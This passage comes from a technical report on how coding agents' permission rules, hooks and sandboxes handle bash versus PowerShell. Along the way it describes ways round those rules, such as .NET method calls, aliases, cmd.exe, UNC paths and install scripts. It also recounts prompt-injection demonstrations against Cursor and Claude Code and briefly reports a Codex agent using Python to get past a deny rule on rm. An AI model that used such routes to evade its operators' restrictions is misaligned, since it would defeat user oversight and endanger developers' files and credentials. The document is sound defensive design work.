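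Anthropic describes replacing command aliases but doesn't mention doing the same for shortened parameter names such as `-rec`, so a rule that depends on the cmdlet's name is more reliable than one that depends on a particular option. Anthropic gives similar advice for bash, calling patterns that try to constrain arguments "fragile".

The published account of PowerShell matching is much shorter than the one for bash and does not list wrappers or read-only cmdlets. An administrator can predict fairly well which bash commands will trigger a prompt, but has to test many PowerShell commands to find out.

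### One policy in both shells

Suppose a team wants its agent to list files freely and never delete them. For bash, the rules might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(ls *)"],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(rm *)",
      "Bash(rmdir *)",
      "Bash(find * -delete*)",
      "Bash(git clean *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The allow line isn't necessary, because `ls` is in the read-only set, but it records what the team intended. The `find` line has no space before its last `*` so that it also matches commands ending in `-delete`. In Claude Code, a pattern that ends with a space and `*` can match a command with no further arguments, but only if the pattern has no other wildcard. `Bash(find * -delete *)` would therefore miss `find build -delete`, although that command would still prompt in Manual mode.

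A literal translation would keep the patterns and change `Bash` to `PowerShell`. That works for `git clean`, because both shells call the same program. It doesn't work for `find`, because the Windows program of that name searches for text inside files and has no `-delete` option. The translated `rm` rule is the most dangerous of the four because it looks correct. Anthropic says that a rule for a cmdlet covers its aliases, but it doesn't say that a rule for an alias such as `rm` covers the cmdlet. The ban might therefore miss `Remove-Item`, the name that Microsoft's documentation uses and a model is likely to write.

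The PowerShell version should start from cmdlet names:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["PowerShell(Get-ChildItem *)"],
    "ask": ["PowerShell(cmd*)"],
    "deny": [
      "PowerShell(Remove-Item *)",
      "PowerShell(git clean *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* has a similar example that allows `Get-ChildItem` and `git commit` and denies `Remove-Item`. On Windows, `rm`, `rmdir`, `rd`, `del`, `erase` and `ri` are aliases for `Remove-Item`, so one deny rule can cover them all. The team should test each alias, because Anthropic's examples of alias matching are all for `Get-ChildItem`. If the team also uses PowerShell on Linux or macOS, it needs rules for `rm` and `rmdir`, because those names run native programs there.

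The ask rule has no counterpart in the bash version. In the June 2026 accident, the agent was working in PowerShell but called cmd.exe to remove a folder. PowerShell parses such a line as a call to cmd.exe with a text argument, so the syntax tree contains no call to `Remove-Item`. Asking about every call to cmd.exe will interrupt some harmless work. A team that rarely needs cmd.exe could avoid the prompts by moving the rule to the deny list.

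Where both tools are available, the team needs both sets of rules. If it can't maintain both, it can deny one tool completely. A deny rule containing only a tool's name removes that tool from the model's context.

Commands can be written to bypass text rules. In a test reported in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), permission rules blocked three of fifteen routes to a protected file, while a sandbox blocked nine. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rules are still useful because an agent that makes an honest mistake usually writes the command in that form.

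### Hooks that watch only one shell

Some organisations need checks that a pattern can't express, such as looking up a command in a company database. They can write a hook that runs before each tool call. The harness sends the hook the tool's name and the command string, and the hook can approve the call, block it or ask the user.

Each hook has a matcher that names the tools it applies to. A team that has used Claude Code on Linux may well have hooks with the matcher `Bash`. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains why these hooks are inadequate on Windows. If Git Bash isn't installed, Claude Code doesn't offer the Bash tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. If Git Bash is installed and the PowerShell tool is on, the model sends most of its commands to PowerShell, so the hook checks few of them. The gap is easy to miss because the hook is still in the settings file and commands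 run normally.

The matcher `Bash|PowerShell` covers both tools, but the script behind it may still look only for `rm`. Anthropic's example for Windows handles both delete commands. It starts the script when a bash command matches `rm *` or a PowerShell command matches `Remove-Item *`, and the script blocks the command if it contains `rm -rf`, or `Remove-Item` followed by `-Recurse`.

That example enforces a narrower policy than "never delete". If the agent tries to delete a single file, the script makes no decision and the normal permission rules apply. The script also searches the original command text, which may still contain aliases instead of cmdlet names. A hook that must enforce a strict policy should parse the command with PowerShell's own parser and compare cmdlet names, as the harness does.

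Anthropic describes the condition that starts a hook as "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for a hard ban. Hooks can also fail, for example because the bash version of the example needs `jq`, a separate program for reading JSON that may not be installed. Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, whoever writes a hook can choose whether the command still runs when the hook fails. A hook that enforces a ban should block the command in that case.

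### Checking the files a command touches

A command's target often matters more than its name. The same cmdlet can delete a build folder, which is routine, or the user's profile, which is a disaster. A checker therefore has to work out which files a command names, convert each path to one standard form, and compare the results with rules about paths.

Unix has a single root folder, `/`, under which every disk appears. Windows has a separate root for each drive and separates folders with backslashes. Claude Code converts Windows paths to a Unix form before matching, so `C:\Users\alice` becomes `/c/Users/alice`. The rule `Read(//c/**/.env)` covers every `.env` file on the C: drive, and `Read(//**/.env)` covers every drive. Both rules start with a double slash because a path that starts with one slash is relative to a folder associated with the settings file. Adapting Unix rules by adding `/c`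 to each one leaves other drives uncovered, including a D: drive like the one the Antigravity user lost.

This conversion doesn't apply to hooks. When Claude Code's file tools write to a file on Windows, the hook receives a path with backslashes, even if it runs in Git Bash. A hook that protects a folder by looking for `/src/` in the path therefore finds no match, and the write goes ahead. Anthropic recommends converting backslashes to forward slashes before comparing paths.

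Case is harder to standardise because systems treat it differently. Cursor's case-sensitive check of its settings file failed on Windows and macOS, but a checker that ignored case everywhere would be wrong on Linux, where `Notes` and `notes` can be two folders and permission to read one shouldn't extend to the other. Under the principle of narrow permissions and broad bans, deny rules can safely ignore case on every system, but allow rules should ignore it only where the file system does.

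A link can make a path inside the project lead to a file outside it. Windows and Unix both have symbolic links, which can point to files or folders, and Windows also has junctions. When one of its file tools requests a path, Claude Code checks both the path as written and the place it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. For example, if a user allows reads in the project but denies them in `~/.ssh`, Claude Code blocks a read through a project link that points to a private key in `~/.ssh`.

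A deny rule can name a link. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and a rule for `/etc` also protects `/private/etc`. Anthropic describes this behaviour only for macOS and Linux, so on Windows it is safer to write the rule for the real folder.

Resolving links works less well for a shell tool than for file tools. When one of Claude Code's file tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place. A shell tool can't do this, because the shell opens the files itself some time after the check. A recursive command also visits folders that it doesn't name, so checking where `build` leads won't reveal a junction three levels below it. In the case that Zhong and colleagues list, Claude Code deleted folders from a user's profile by following junctions.

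Path rules also work only if the checker can identify which arguments are paths. Claude Code applies its rules about reading and editing to its own file tools, to redirections and to bash commands that it recognises, such as `cat`, `head`, `sed` and `tee`. Anthropic names no PowerShell cmdlets in that list, so an administrator would need to test whether a rule against reading a file also stops `Get-Content`, the PowerShell counterpart of `cat`. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, parses commands in both shells to find paths. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, OpenCode works out the full path of each argument to a file command and asks the user about any path outside the project.

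In PowerShell, even a correctly identified path may not refer to a file. PowerShell presents the registry, environment variables (`Env:`) and certificates (`Cert:`) as drives, and `Get-ChildItem` can list any of them. The rule that lets an agent "list files freely" therefore also lets it list environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. Claude Code already guards against a similar risk in bash by asking about `ps` commands that could print environment variables.

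A checker ported from Unix is unlikely to account for such drives, because `ls` lists only what is in the file system. For PowerShell, the checker should first identify the type of drive a path belongs to, then apply file rules only to drives that hold files and ask the user to approve access to the rest. Claude Code's existing rules let a team do part of this by adding an ask rule such as `PowerShell(Get-ChildItem *Env:*)`, which takes priority over the allow rule.

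### Network paths and credentials

A UNC path such as `\\server\share\notes.txt` names a file on another machine. When a program looks up the path, Windows contacts that machine and may try to sign in with the user's credentials. It normally sends a response calculated from the password, which whoever runs the other machine can use to test password guesses or, in some networks, pass on to sign in elsewhere. The file doesn't have to exist. A command that only reads can therefore expose credentials, and an attacker who has injected instructions into a README only needs to get the agent to look up such a path.

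UNC paths also make the checker a possible source of the leak. To follow links, a checker queries the operating system, and for a UNC path that query can contact the other machine before the check is complete. The checker should standardise the separators, recognise a network path from its text alone and get the user's approval before looking it up. Anthropic gives the same reason for refusing most network paths as working directories.

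In Manual mode on Windows, Claude Code asks before running a bash or PowerShell command with a UNC path among its arguments, even if the command would otherwise count as read-only. Version 2.1.292 made the check stricter for the built-in file-reading tools. Allow rules and hook approvals no longer bypass the prompt for these tools, and in auto mode the prompt goes to the user instead of the classifier. The mode that bypasses all permissions still skips it.

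Developers who regularly need a shared folder can give it a drive letter and name that drive when they start Claude Code. They then choose which machine to connect to themselves, before the agent has read anything that might contain an injection. However, a path beginning with `Z:` may lead to another machine, so a checker can't treat a drive letter as proof that a file is local.

Anthropic recommends against enabling WebDAV, an older way of opening folders over the web, on Windows. It may let Claude Code bypass the permission system by triggering requests to remote machines.

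Unix has a narrower version of the problem. Some macOS and Linux systems automatically connect to a file server when a program opens a path under `/net`, and Claude Code's file tools also prompt the user about those paths. Anthropic mentions credential loss only for Windows. A Unix checker's designer can reasonably treat looking up a file name as harmless, but a direct port to Windows would keep that assumption.

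### How other agents match commands

The code editor Visual Studio Code also checks each part of a compound command separately. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a single list of rules for all terminals, which sets each command name or pattern to `true` or `false`. A line runs without approval only if every part matches a `true` rule and no part matches a `false` one. By default, common read-only commands run automatically, while `rm` and `del` need approval.

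These rules can't fully express the team's policy. A `false` rule makes the editor ask before running a command but doesn't block it, so "never delete" becomes "ask before deleting". To block deletions, the team would need a hook or a sandbox. In sessions that use GitHub Copilot's harness, read-only and sandboxed commands can run before the editor checks the rules, so a matching `false` rule doesn't always produce a prompt.

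The editor splits commands using tree-sitter, a parsing library with separate grammars for bash and PowerShell. Microsoft warns that these grammars may miss commands in a line, and that the editor uses the bash grammar for zsh and fish despite differences in syntax. Microsoft calls automatic approval a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Anthropic describes its own rules in very similar terms.

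Codex instead uses its rules to determine which commands may run outside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. A command that no rule allows can often still run inside the sandbox, where by default it can write only to the workspace and has no network access. A rule's failure to match therefore matters less in Codex than in a harness without a sandbox.

Codex compares lists of arguments instead of text. The rule `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches any command that begins with those three arguments. For bash, zsh and sh, Codex splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as one command, so an allow rule for a command inside it doesn't apply. This is simpler than Claude Code's approach and easier to get right, but ordinary commands that use these features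 don't benefit from their allow rules. OpenAI doesn't describe equivalent splitting for PowerShell.

Codex lets whoever writes a rule list commands that the rule should and shouldn't match, and it tests these examples when it loads the rule. This would be useful in any port of the rules. If a team copied its `rm` rule to PowerShell and listed `Remove-Item` as a command to match, the team would discover at startup that the rule doesn't match that command.

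The agents also resolve conflicts between rules differently. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so a later allow rule can make an exception to an earlier ban. This suits people who want exceptions, but a carelessly added allow rule can undo a ban, which can't happen under Claude Code's order.

| Agent | Which rule wins | Effect of the strictest rule | Documented handling of PowerShell |
|---|---|---|---|
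| Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow | blocks the command | syntax tree; replaces common aliases; ignores case |
| VS Code | `false` over `true` | asks the user | tree-sitter grammar that may miss some commands |
| Codex | the strictest match | blocks the command | splitting described only for bash, zsh and sh |
| OpenCode | the last match | blocks the command | tree-sitter grammar; resolves paths in arguments |

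## Handling code that is downloaded and run

Rules about names and paths apply to the text of a command. When a command downloads a program and runs it, most of what the machine will do isn't in that text, and the checker has only a web address or a package name to judge. This pattern, called download-and-execute, is common in real attacks, but it is also a normal part of setting up a software project, which makes it harder to police than deletion.

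### Fetch, hand over, run

Download-and-execute has three stages. A program fetches code from another machine. The code is then handed over, through a file, a pipe or a variable, to a shell, an installer or the operating system, which runs it. Defences can act at any of these stages, but attackers can also hide any of them.

MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues the techniques of real attackers in a reference called ATT&CK. It classifies downloading code as "ingress tool transfer" and usually classifies running it as "command and scripting interpreter". MITRE's *Ingress Tool Transfer* (2017) lists `curl`, `wget` and `scp` among the usual tools on Linux and macOS, and PowerShell commands, `certutil` and even `copy` on Windows.

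On Unix, the usual way to download and run code is to pipe a fetched script straight into a shell. The script isn't saved to a file, so no copy remains to examine afterwards. Bash also executes a piped script as it reads it, so the first lines can run before the last have arrived. A checker can easily recognise a pipe that ends in `bash` or `python`, but it can't determine what code will come through it.

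An agent can also download a script with one command and run it with another several minutes later, so neither command shows both the download and the execution. To catch this, the harness has to record which files came from the network, or treat every script as unknown code unless the agent wrote it or the user supplied it.

PowerShell can download and run code entirely in memory. One expression fetches text, and the `Invoke-Expression` cmdlet runs it as code in the existing PowerShell process. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* notes that downloaded programs can run in memory or from disk. The syntax tree shows the call to `Invoke-Expression` but not the code it will run, which is unknown until the fetch finishes. The fetch may be a .NET method call, which a checker that examines only commands will miss.

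Passing downloaded code to an interpreter is easier to check than the download itself. A checker can ask the user about any `Invoke-Expression` whose argument isn't a fixed string, and parse fixed strings as further commands. In bash, it can do the same for `eval`, `bash -c` and pipes into an interpreter. Rules about downloads need more care on Windows because the same name can run different commands. In Windows PowerShell 5.1, `curl` is an alias for a cmdlet, but in PowerShell 7 it runs the separate `curl` program.

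### Signed Windows programs that fetch files

Windows ships with several programs that can download files in addition to their main job. For example, `certutil` manages security certificates, but attackers have often used it to download their tools. `copy` can also fetch remote files, because its source can be a UNC path.

These programs carry Microsoft's digital signature. MITRE's *System Binary Proxy Execution* (2018) explains that a Windows system that validates signatures will typically let a signed program run, so an attacker can use one to run something the system would otherwise block. Some of them, such as `regsvr32` and `msiexec`, can run content from another machine when given the content's address, so one trusted program performs all three stages. Linux has a weaker version of the problem. MITRE's example is `split`, which normally cuts a file into pieces but can also start other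 commands.

A checker ported from Unix will cover `curl` and `wget` but probably not `certutil`. Adding programs like `certutil` to the deny list does little harm, because a coding agent rarely needs them. *Ingress Tool Transfer*, a guide to the same technique from the security company Red Canary, also suggests using the Windows firewall to block outgoing connections from the ones attackers commonly abuse. Any such list will be incomplete, so it works better as a supplement to network limits than as a replacement.

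### Package installers

A package installer carries out all three stages by design. `npm install` downloads a project's JavaScript dependencies, and for most of npm's history it also ran any install scripts they contained. When a Python package arrives as source code with a set-up script, `pip install` runs that script.

Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion to profile developer environments* (2026) describes a campaign that relied on install scripts. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one, hoping that an installer will pick the public copy. In this campaign, the package's install script fetched a second program from the attacker's server, saved it in a temporary folder and ran it, so a checker could have examined only the `npm install` command.

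Version 12 of npm was released on 8 July 2026. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), it no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. It also refuses dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them. The Git restriction closes a gap that remained even with scripts turned off, since a Git dependency could include a configuration file that made npm run a different program in place of `git`, as GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains. A rival installer, pnpm, had turned off dependency scripts in January 2025, according to registry dates checked by the blogger Stéphane Robert.

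The new default has two weak points for agents. First, Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, notes that npm records script approvals in the project's `package.json` file, which developers are meant to share. A cloned repository can therefore arrive with its author's approvals. Second, an agent can approve scripts itself, and it has a reason to when a package doesn't work because its script didn't run. A checker should treat the approval command, and edits to the approvals in `package.json`, as requests for new permissions.

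Malicious packages don't need install scripts. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that somebody published more than 700 packages in 48 hours, many apparently under the kind of names that language models invent. The harmful code ran when a developer's program loaded the package, and it installed remote-control software on Windows, macOS or Linux. An agent that guesses a package name wrongly could install one of these without prompt injection, and would then run the harmful code when it ran the project's tests.

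### Download marks on Windows and macOS

Lawrence (2016), in *Downloads and the Mark-of-the-Web*, describes how a browser or mail program on Windows attaches a small hidden record, called the Mark of the Web, to each download. The record includes a number for the zone the file came from, and 3 means the internet. If the user later opens a marked program from Windows Explorer, Windows checks the program's reputation and signature and may ask for confirmation.

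Agents mostly avoid this protection unintentionally. The program that downloads a file has to write the mark, and many programs don't, including the copy of `curl` that comes with Windows and scripts that download through .NET. A file also loses its mark when somebody copies it to a disk format that can't store it, as on some USB drives. Some archive programs don't pass the mark on to the files they extract. MITRE's *Mark-of-the-Web Bypass* lists several groups that have hidden malware in disk images for this reason.

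According to Lawrence, Windows doesn't show the usual prompts or run the usual checks when cmd.exe or PowerShell starts a file, even if the file is marked. PowerShell's execution policy can take the mark into account, but only for script files. A harness could mark every file its own tools download. This would help if the user later opened one from Explorer, but it wouldn't stop the agent from running one.

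Windows 11 has a stricter option called Smart App Control, which evaluates all the code that Windows and its script engines load, however that code is started. It suits an office computer better than a developer's, since developers regularly run unsigned programs they have just compiled.

macOS has had a similar mark, the quarantine attribute, since version 10.5, according to the encyclopedia article *Mark of the Web*. Gatekeeper, the macOS component that checks downloaded software, uses it to decide which files need checking. The attribute has the same weakness as the Windows mark, because command-line programs such as `curl` don't normally set it. Neither system can mark a script that goes straight from the network into a shell, because there is no file to mark.

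### Scanning scripts as they run

Windows has another defence, the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which doesn't depend on files. It lets a program pass text to the installed antivirus software before acting on that text. According to *Security features*, a page of the PowerShell documentation, PowerShell has sent every script block through AMSI since version 5.1, and has also sent calls to .NET methods since version 7.3.

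AMSI is well placed to catch code that PowerShell downloads and evaluates in memory. An attacker can encode a script repeatedly to hide its purpose, but PowerShell can run it only after it has been decoded into plain code. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* explains that AMSI scans it at that point. A command checker runs earlier, when the code may still be encoded or on another machine.

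AMSI doesn't cover every language that runs on a developer's machine. Microsoft lists PowerShell, VBScript, JScript and recent versions of .NET Framework among those it supports, and says it doesn't support Python or Perl. Node.js, which runs npm's install scripts, isn't on the list either. A malicious set-up script in a Python package can therefore run without AMSI scanning it, unless it calls PowerShell.

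The antivirus software may also miss commands that aren't malware but that the user wouldn't want. For example, a short script that uploads a folder may look like a backup. AMSI is still worth having, and because any Windows program can call it, a harness could submit fetched text for scanning before passing it to any interpreter.

A typical Linux system has neither a download mark that the shell respects nor a built-in equivalent of AMSI. Its package manager usually verifies signatures on software from the distribution's own repositories, but this doesn't cover packages installed through npm or pip, or scripts from web pages. A newly downloaded file normally lacks execute permission, which prevents some accidents but gives little protection, since an agent can grant the permission or pass the file to bash as a script. Linux users may install security software that does more, but a tool's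 designer can't assume it is present.

### Why a ban doesn't work

A complete ban on downloading and running code would keep an agent from doing its ordinary work, and its users would soon switch the ban off. A developer who asks an agent to run a project's tests is usually also asking it to install the project's dependencies. The official instructions for some popular tools, including Rust and Homebrew, use a single command line to fetch a script from the web and run it in a shell.

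A narrower ban on the visible pattern doesn't cover packages, the route that the npm campaigns used. It may also push the agent toward workarounds. An agent that can't use `curl` can do the same job with a few lines of Python, much as the Codex agent did when its deny list blocked `rm`.

Checking the command text for approved addresses is unreliable. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude Code rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub. The rule fails to match a harmless command if an option comes before the address or if the address starts with `https` instead of `http`. The text also may not show the real destination, because a short link can redirect elsewhere and a variable can hold the address.

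### Two demonstrations against coding agents

At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, NVIDIA's security researchers presented an attack aimed at Windows developers. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes how they first planted a GitHub issue with an instruction to run a command that would download and execute a PowerShell script. A demonstration agent from Anthropic, which worked from screenshots, followed the instruction. Cursor, which read the issue as text, warned the user and refused.

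The researchers then moved the same step into a Python package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project's dependencies. When a user who had automatic command execution switched on asked Cursor to review open pull requests, the agent installed the dependencies to test the changes. The package's set-up script ran and gave the researchers control of the machine. They had also disguised the PowerShell script until it got past the basic protections of Windows Defender, the built-in antivirus software.

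Cursor responded differently to the same dangerous step in the two attempts, depending on what the model or checker could read. In the successful attack, the agent ran an ordinary install command. A defence against this attack has to limit what the installer and its child processes can do. NVIDIA recommends that designers assume an attacker can control the model's output, require approval for sensitive commands, and run fully autonomous agents in an isolated virtual machine with limited network access.

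Mozilla's AI security group, 0DIN, showed in June 2026 that an attacker could keep the harmful code out of the repository. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a project with ordinary-looking set-up instructions. Claude Code tried to get the project running, got an error message with a recommended set-up command, and ran it. A script in the project then fetched text from the internet and executed it, which gave the researchers a shell with the developer's rights.

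Hall and Engelbrecht conclude that no scanner or human reviewer could have found the payload in the repository. That is true, but the repository did contain the script that fetched the payload, and a careful reviewer could have objected to a script that executes whatever it receives. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a set-up command will really run, including the contents of any script and anything the script fetches. Showing what the script fetches is difficult because the attacker can change the remote text between the inspection and the run. If the harness can't save the fetched code and run that exact copy, it has to limit what the script can do while it runs.

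Network restrictions could have interrupted this attack at two points: when the script fetched its instructions and when the resulting shell connected to the attacker's server. The fetch used DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of host names. A sandbox that filters web traffic but allows DNS lookups would therefore have let the fetch through, and could have stopped the attack only by blocking the later connection.

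Neither demonstration included a success rate, so they don't show how often such attacks would work. Newer models may also be more suspicious of unfamiliar set-up scripts. But a model that is good at refusing obviously harmful instructions could still install the wrong package, because the attacks didn't require the model to accept such an instruction.

### Four ways to handle downloads

A designer can ask the user about every download, allow only named hosts, inspect downloaded code before running it, or block network access. The sources of harm are those in the threat model above.

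| Choice | Main cost | Agent's mistakes | Prompt injection | Hostile code in a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | the user's attention | may catch a wrong package name | may catch an odd address or package | rarely stops it |
| Allow named hosts | keeping the list up to date | little effect | blocks the attacker's own servers, but not shared hosts | can block later downloads and stolen data |
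| Fetch first and inspect | time, and a competent reader | catches the wrong script or package | catches the plainer cases | catches only what is in the saved copy |
| Cut off the network | no new installs | prevents wrong downloads | prevents downloads and uploads | can't stop damage to local files |

**Asking every time** needs only the prompts that most harnesses already have. But it would produce many prompts, which would add to approval fatigue, and an install command doesn't look dangerous. A harness can make the prompts more useful by asking only when the agent adds a package that the project doesn't already list, and by showing the package's name, its source and whether it has an install script.

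**An allowlist of hosts** works best when the operating system enforces it, because it then applies equally to `curl`, `certutil` and a script inside a package. Anthropic recommends denying `curl` and similar commands and having the agent use Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which can have a rule for each domain. But a deny rule doesn't match the same program called by its full path or from inside another shell, so Anthropic advises also using the sandbox's network list where the restriction must hold.

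An allowlist of network hosts can't block every malicious download, because developers need hosts where anyone can publish. NVIDIA's researchers kept their PowerShell script in a GitHub repository, so an allowlist that included GitHub would have permitted the download. It could still have stopped the script from connecting back to the researchers. The npm and Python registries pose the same problem, since malicious packages come from the same host as the good ones.

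**Saving a downloaded script to a file before running it** lets a person, a scanner or a model inspect it. The harness must then run the saved copy rather than download the script again, because the server can send different text the second time. Inspection works reasonably well for a short installer script but poorly for compiled programs or a project with hundreds of dependencies. A model that reads the code is also exposed to any prompt injections in it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes injections scattered through a library's source code that caused Claude Code and Codex to act against users who had asked for a security review.

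Waiting to install a new release takes less work than inspecting it, and other people may find the problem first. Version 11 of pnpm ignores new releases for 24 hours by default, according to Robert. This helps against a hijacked update that somebody notices quickly, but not against a malicious package that has gone unnoticed for weeks.

**Cutting off the network** is the only one of the four measures that stops every fetch, whatever program attempts it. It also keeps hostile code from sending out keys, though not from deleting files. Few projects can do without the network entirely, but many need it only while installing dependencies.

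For the cloned repository in the earlier example, the harness could therefore work in two steps. It would first install the dependencies with install scripts turned off, no access to keys, and network access limited to the package registry. It would then disconnect the network and run the tests, which is when a malicious library could first run. If a package needs its install script to compile itself, the user could approve that package by name. On Linux, a sandbox can enforce the restrictions in both steps. With Claude Code's unsandboxed PowerShell tool on Windows, the developer would need a virtual machine, or firewall rules that cover the shell and every process it starts.

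## Accounting for the objects PowerShell can reach

.NET method calls can download code, delete files, stop processes and start programs. A designer who has good rules for every cmdlet still has to decide what to do about the rest of the language.

### Why command names reveal less in PowerShell

By itself, bash can change directory, set variables, send signals to processes and open files through redirections, but it normally has to start a program to delete a file or search a folder. A checker that identifies every program and redirection in a bash line can therefore determine roughly what the line can do, unless one of the programs is an interpreter such as Python.

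PowerShell is an interpreter with access to .NET. According to Microsoft, it first tries to read its input as an expression and treats anything else as a command. A line can therefore do useful work without containing a command. For example, `[math]::Sqrt(16)` calls a method of .NET's `Math` type and returns 4. The brackets name the type, and the double colon calls one of its static methods, which don't need an existing object. The same notation works for much more powerful types. Safari Books Online's *Working with the .NET Framework* gives the example of `System.Diagnostics.Process`, which can start and stop programs.

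A checker that collects the commands in a line's syntax tree and approves the line if all of them are allowed will also approve a line that contains no commands. For `[math]::Sqrt(16)` the list of commands is empty, so the line passes, as would any other line made up only of method calls. A safer checker approves a line only when it has recognised every part.

Objects that cmdlets return have methods too. In an example from Microsoft's *about_Methods*, `(Get-Process Notepad).Kill()` closes Notepad. Its only command is `Get-Process`, which just reads information, so a deny rule for `Stop-Process` doesn't match. The team policy in the earlier example has the same gap. It allows `Get-ChildItem` and bans `Remove-Item`, but the file objects that `Get-ChildItem` returns have methods that copy, move and delete the files. When a script calls one of these methods on a list of files, PowerShell normally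 runs it on each file, so a short expression can affect a whole folder. Anthropic explains how Claude Code matches the commands in a PowerShell tree but doesn't say how it treats method calls, so the team would have to test whether method calls trigger a prompt.

On Windows, PowerShell can also use two older interfaces. COM lets one program use objects that another provides, so a script can make Excel open a workbook and recalculate it. Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) is a system service that reports information about the machine, such as how much disk space is free. It can also make changes, and one of its methods starts a program. When a script uses that method, the WMI service, rather than the shell, starts the new process. PowerShell on Linux and macOS has .NET but neither of these interfaces.

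### Reading one file by cmdlet and by method

Each of these lines reads the same text file:

```powershell
Get-Content "$PWD\notes.txt"
[System.IO.File]::ReadAllText("$PWD\notes.txt")
```

`$PWD` stands for PowerShell's current folder. The tree for the first line contains a `Get-Content` command with one argument. The tree for the second contains a method call, with a type, a method name and an argument, but no command, so a rule that denies `Get-Content` does not match it.

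A rule for `ReadAllText` would help only a little. Microsoft's (2023) comparison of ways to count the words in a novel also uses `File.OpenHandle`, `File.Open` and `File.OpenText`, each with a different method for reading the contents. A rule for the whole `File` type would cover all of these, but other .NET types can also open files.

The checker also has to resolve relative paths differently for cmdlets and .NET methods. Microsoft explains that cmdlets start from PowerShell's current location, while .NET methods start from the working directory of the process. Changing location in PowerShell doesn't change the process's working directory. If PowerShell starts in `C:\work` and the agent moves to `C:\work\app`, `Get-Content notes.txt` reads the copy in `app`, but `ReadAllText('notes.txt')` reads the one in `C:\work`. A checker that resolves both paths from the same folder will check the wrong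 file for one of them. `ReadAllText` is easier to check in one respect, because it accepts only file-system paths and can't read the registry or environment variables through PowerShell's drives.

On Linux, an agent can avoid a rule about `cat` by using Python:

```bash
python3 -c 'print(open("notes.txt").read())'
```

Anthropic says that Claude Code's file rules don't cover a Python or Node script that opens files itself, and recommends a sandbox to cover those. The .NET call is similar, because a rule about the usual command for reading a file misses it too. A sandbox that hides `notes.txt` would stop both the Python read and the .NET read, because the operating system checks access regardless of the language used.

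The two cases differ more for a checker. On Linux, the name `python3` appears in the command, so one ask rule can cover every method Python has for reading a file, as long as the agent uses that name. In PowerShell, the shell itself is the interpreter, and the harness starts it for every command, so an ask rule for the interpreter would apply to every command.

A checker can judge a simple .NET call in PowerShell more precisely than a line of Python run from bash, because PowerShell's parser separates the call into a type, a method and an argument. A bash parser returns the Python code as a single string, so the checker would need a second parser for Python and others for Perl and JavaScript.

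Bash can also read a file without starting a program, since `$(< notes.txt)` inserts the file's contents into the command. But bash has few such features, and a designer can list them, while .NET has thousands of types, and any package can add more. Many Windows developers also have Python installed, so a Windows checker has to handle both .NET calls and Python code.

### Constructs a checker has to recognise

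Developers call .NET methods from PowerShell for arithmetic, dates, text and file paths. Microsoft's *PowerShell scripting performance considerations* says scripts that use .NET directly tend to run faster than scripts built from cmdlets, although it recommends cmdlets unless speed matters. If the code names a type, a checker can look up the type and method together. The checker must first standardise the type's name, because PowerShell ignores case and accepts `[IO.File]` for `[System.IO.File]`.

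If a method belongs to an object, as `AddDays` does, the syntax tree often doesn't include the object's type. The type is clear in `'this is rocket science'.Replace('rocket', 'rock')`, because the object is a quoted string, but not when the object comes from a variable. A method's effect can also depend on its arguments. For example, a file object's `CopyTo` method overwrites an existing file only if its second argument is true.

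A method call can also look like an ordinary command. `'abc' | ForEach-Object ToUpper` calls the string's `ToUpper` method, but `ToUpper` appears in the syntax tree as a plain argument to a cmdlet. A checker that treats `ForEach-Object` as harmless still has to examine that argument.

**Object creation.** A script can create an object with the `New-Object` cmdlet, with a type's `new` method, or by converting a value, as in `[version]'7.4'`. Ordinary scripts create lists, timers and web clients in these ways. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Wrapping up the .NET Framework* describes how people use .NET or an old COM object when PowerShell has no command for a job.

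The tree usually includes a .NET object's type name. The checker can't treat creation as harmless, because creating a file-stream object, for example, can empty an existing file. COM objects are harder to check because their names are strings that Windows looks up in the registry to find an installed program, so the code that runs depends on the machine.

**WMI queries and methods.** Developers use WMI to find out which services are running or how much memory a machine has. `Get-CimInstance` reads this information and `Invoke-CimMethod` calls methods, so the checker can tell reads from method calls by the cmdlet name. To judge a method call, the checker also has to compare the WMI class and method names with a list, which it can do only if the command gives them as fixed strings.

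The `Add-Type` cmdlet can compile C# source code and load the result into the PowerShell process. Developers use it to call Windows functions that have no cmdlet, or to speed up a slow calculation. PowerShell's parser treats the C# source as a string, so the checker can detect that the command will compile code but needs a C# parser to analyse that code. Scripts more often use `Add-Type` to load a standard library by name, which the checker can recognise from the parameters.

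**Names computed at run time.** PowerShell's `&` operator runs a command whose name is in quotation marks or a variable. Windows developers often need it because many program paths contain spaces, as in `& 'C:\Program Files\Git\cmd\git.exe' status`. The parser can return the name in that example because it is a fixed string. If the name is in a variable, the parser's `GetCommandName` function returns null, according to Microsoft. A checker has to treat null as an unknown command, because treating it as no command would let the line through. Since PowerShell 4.0, method names can also come from variables.

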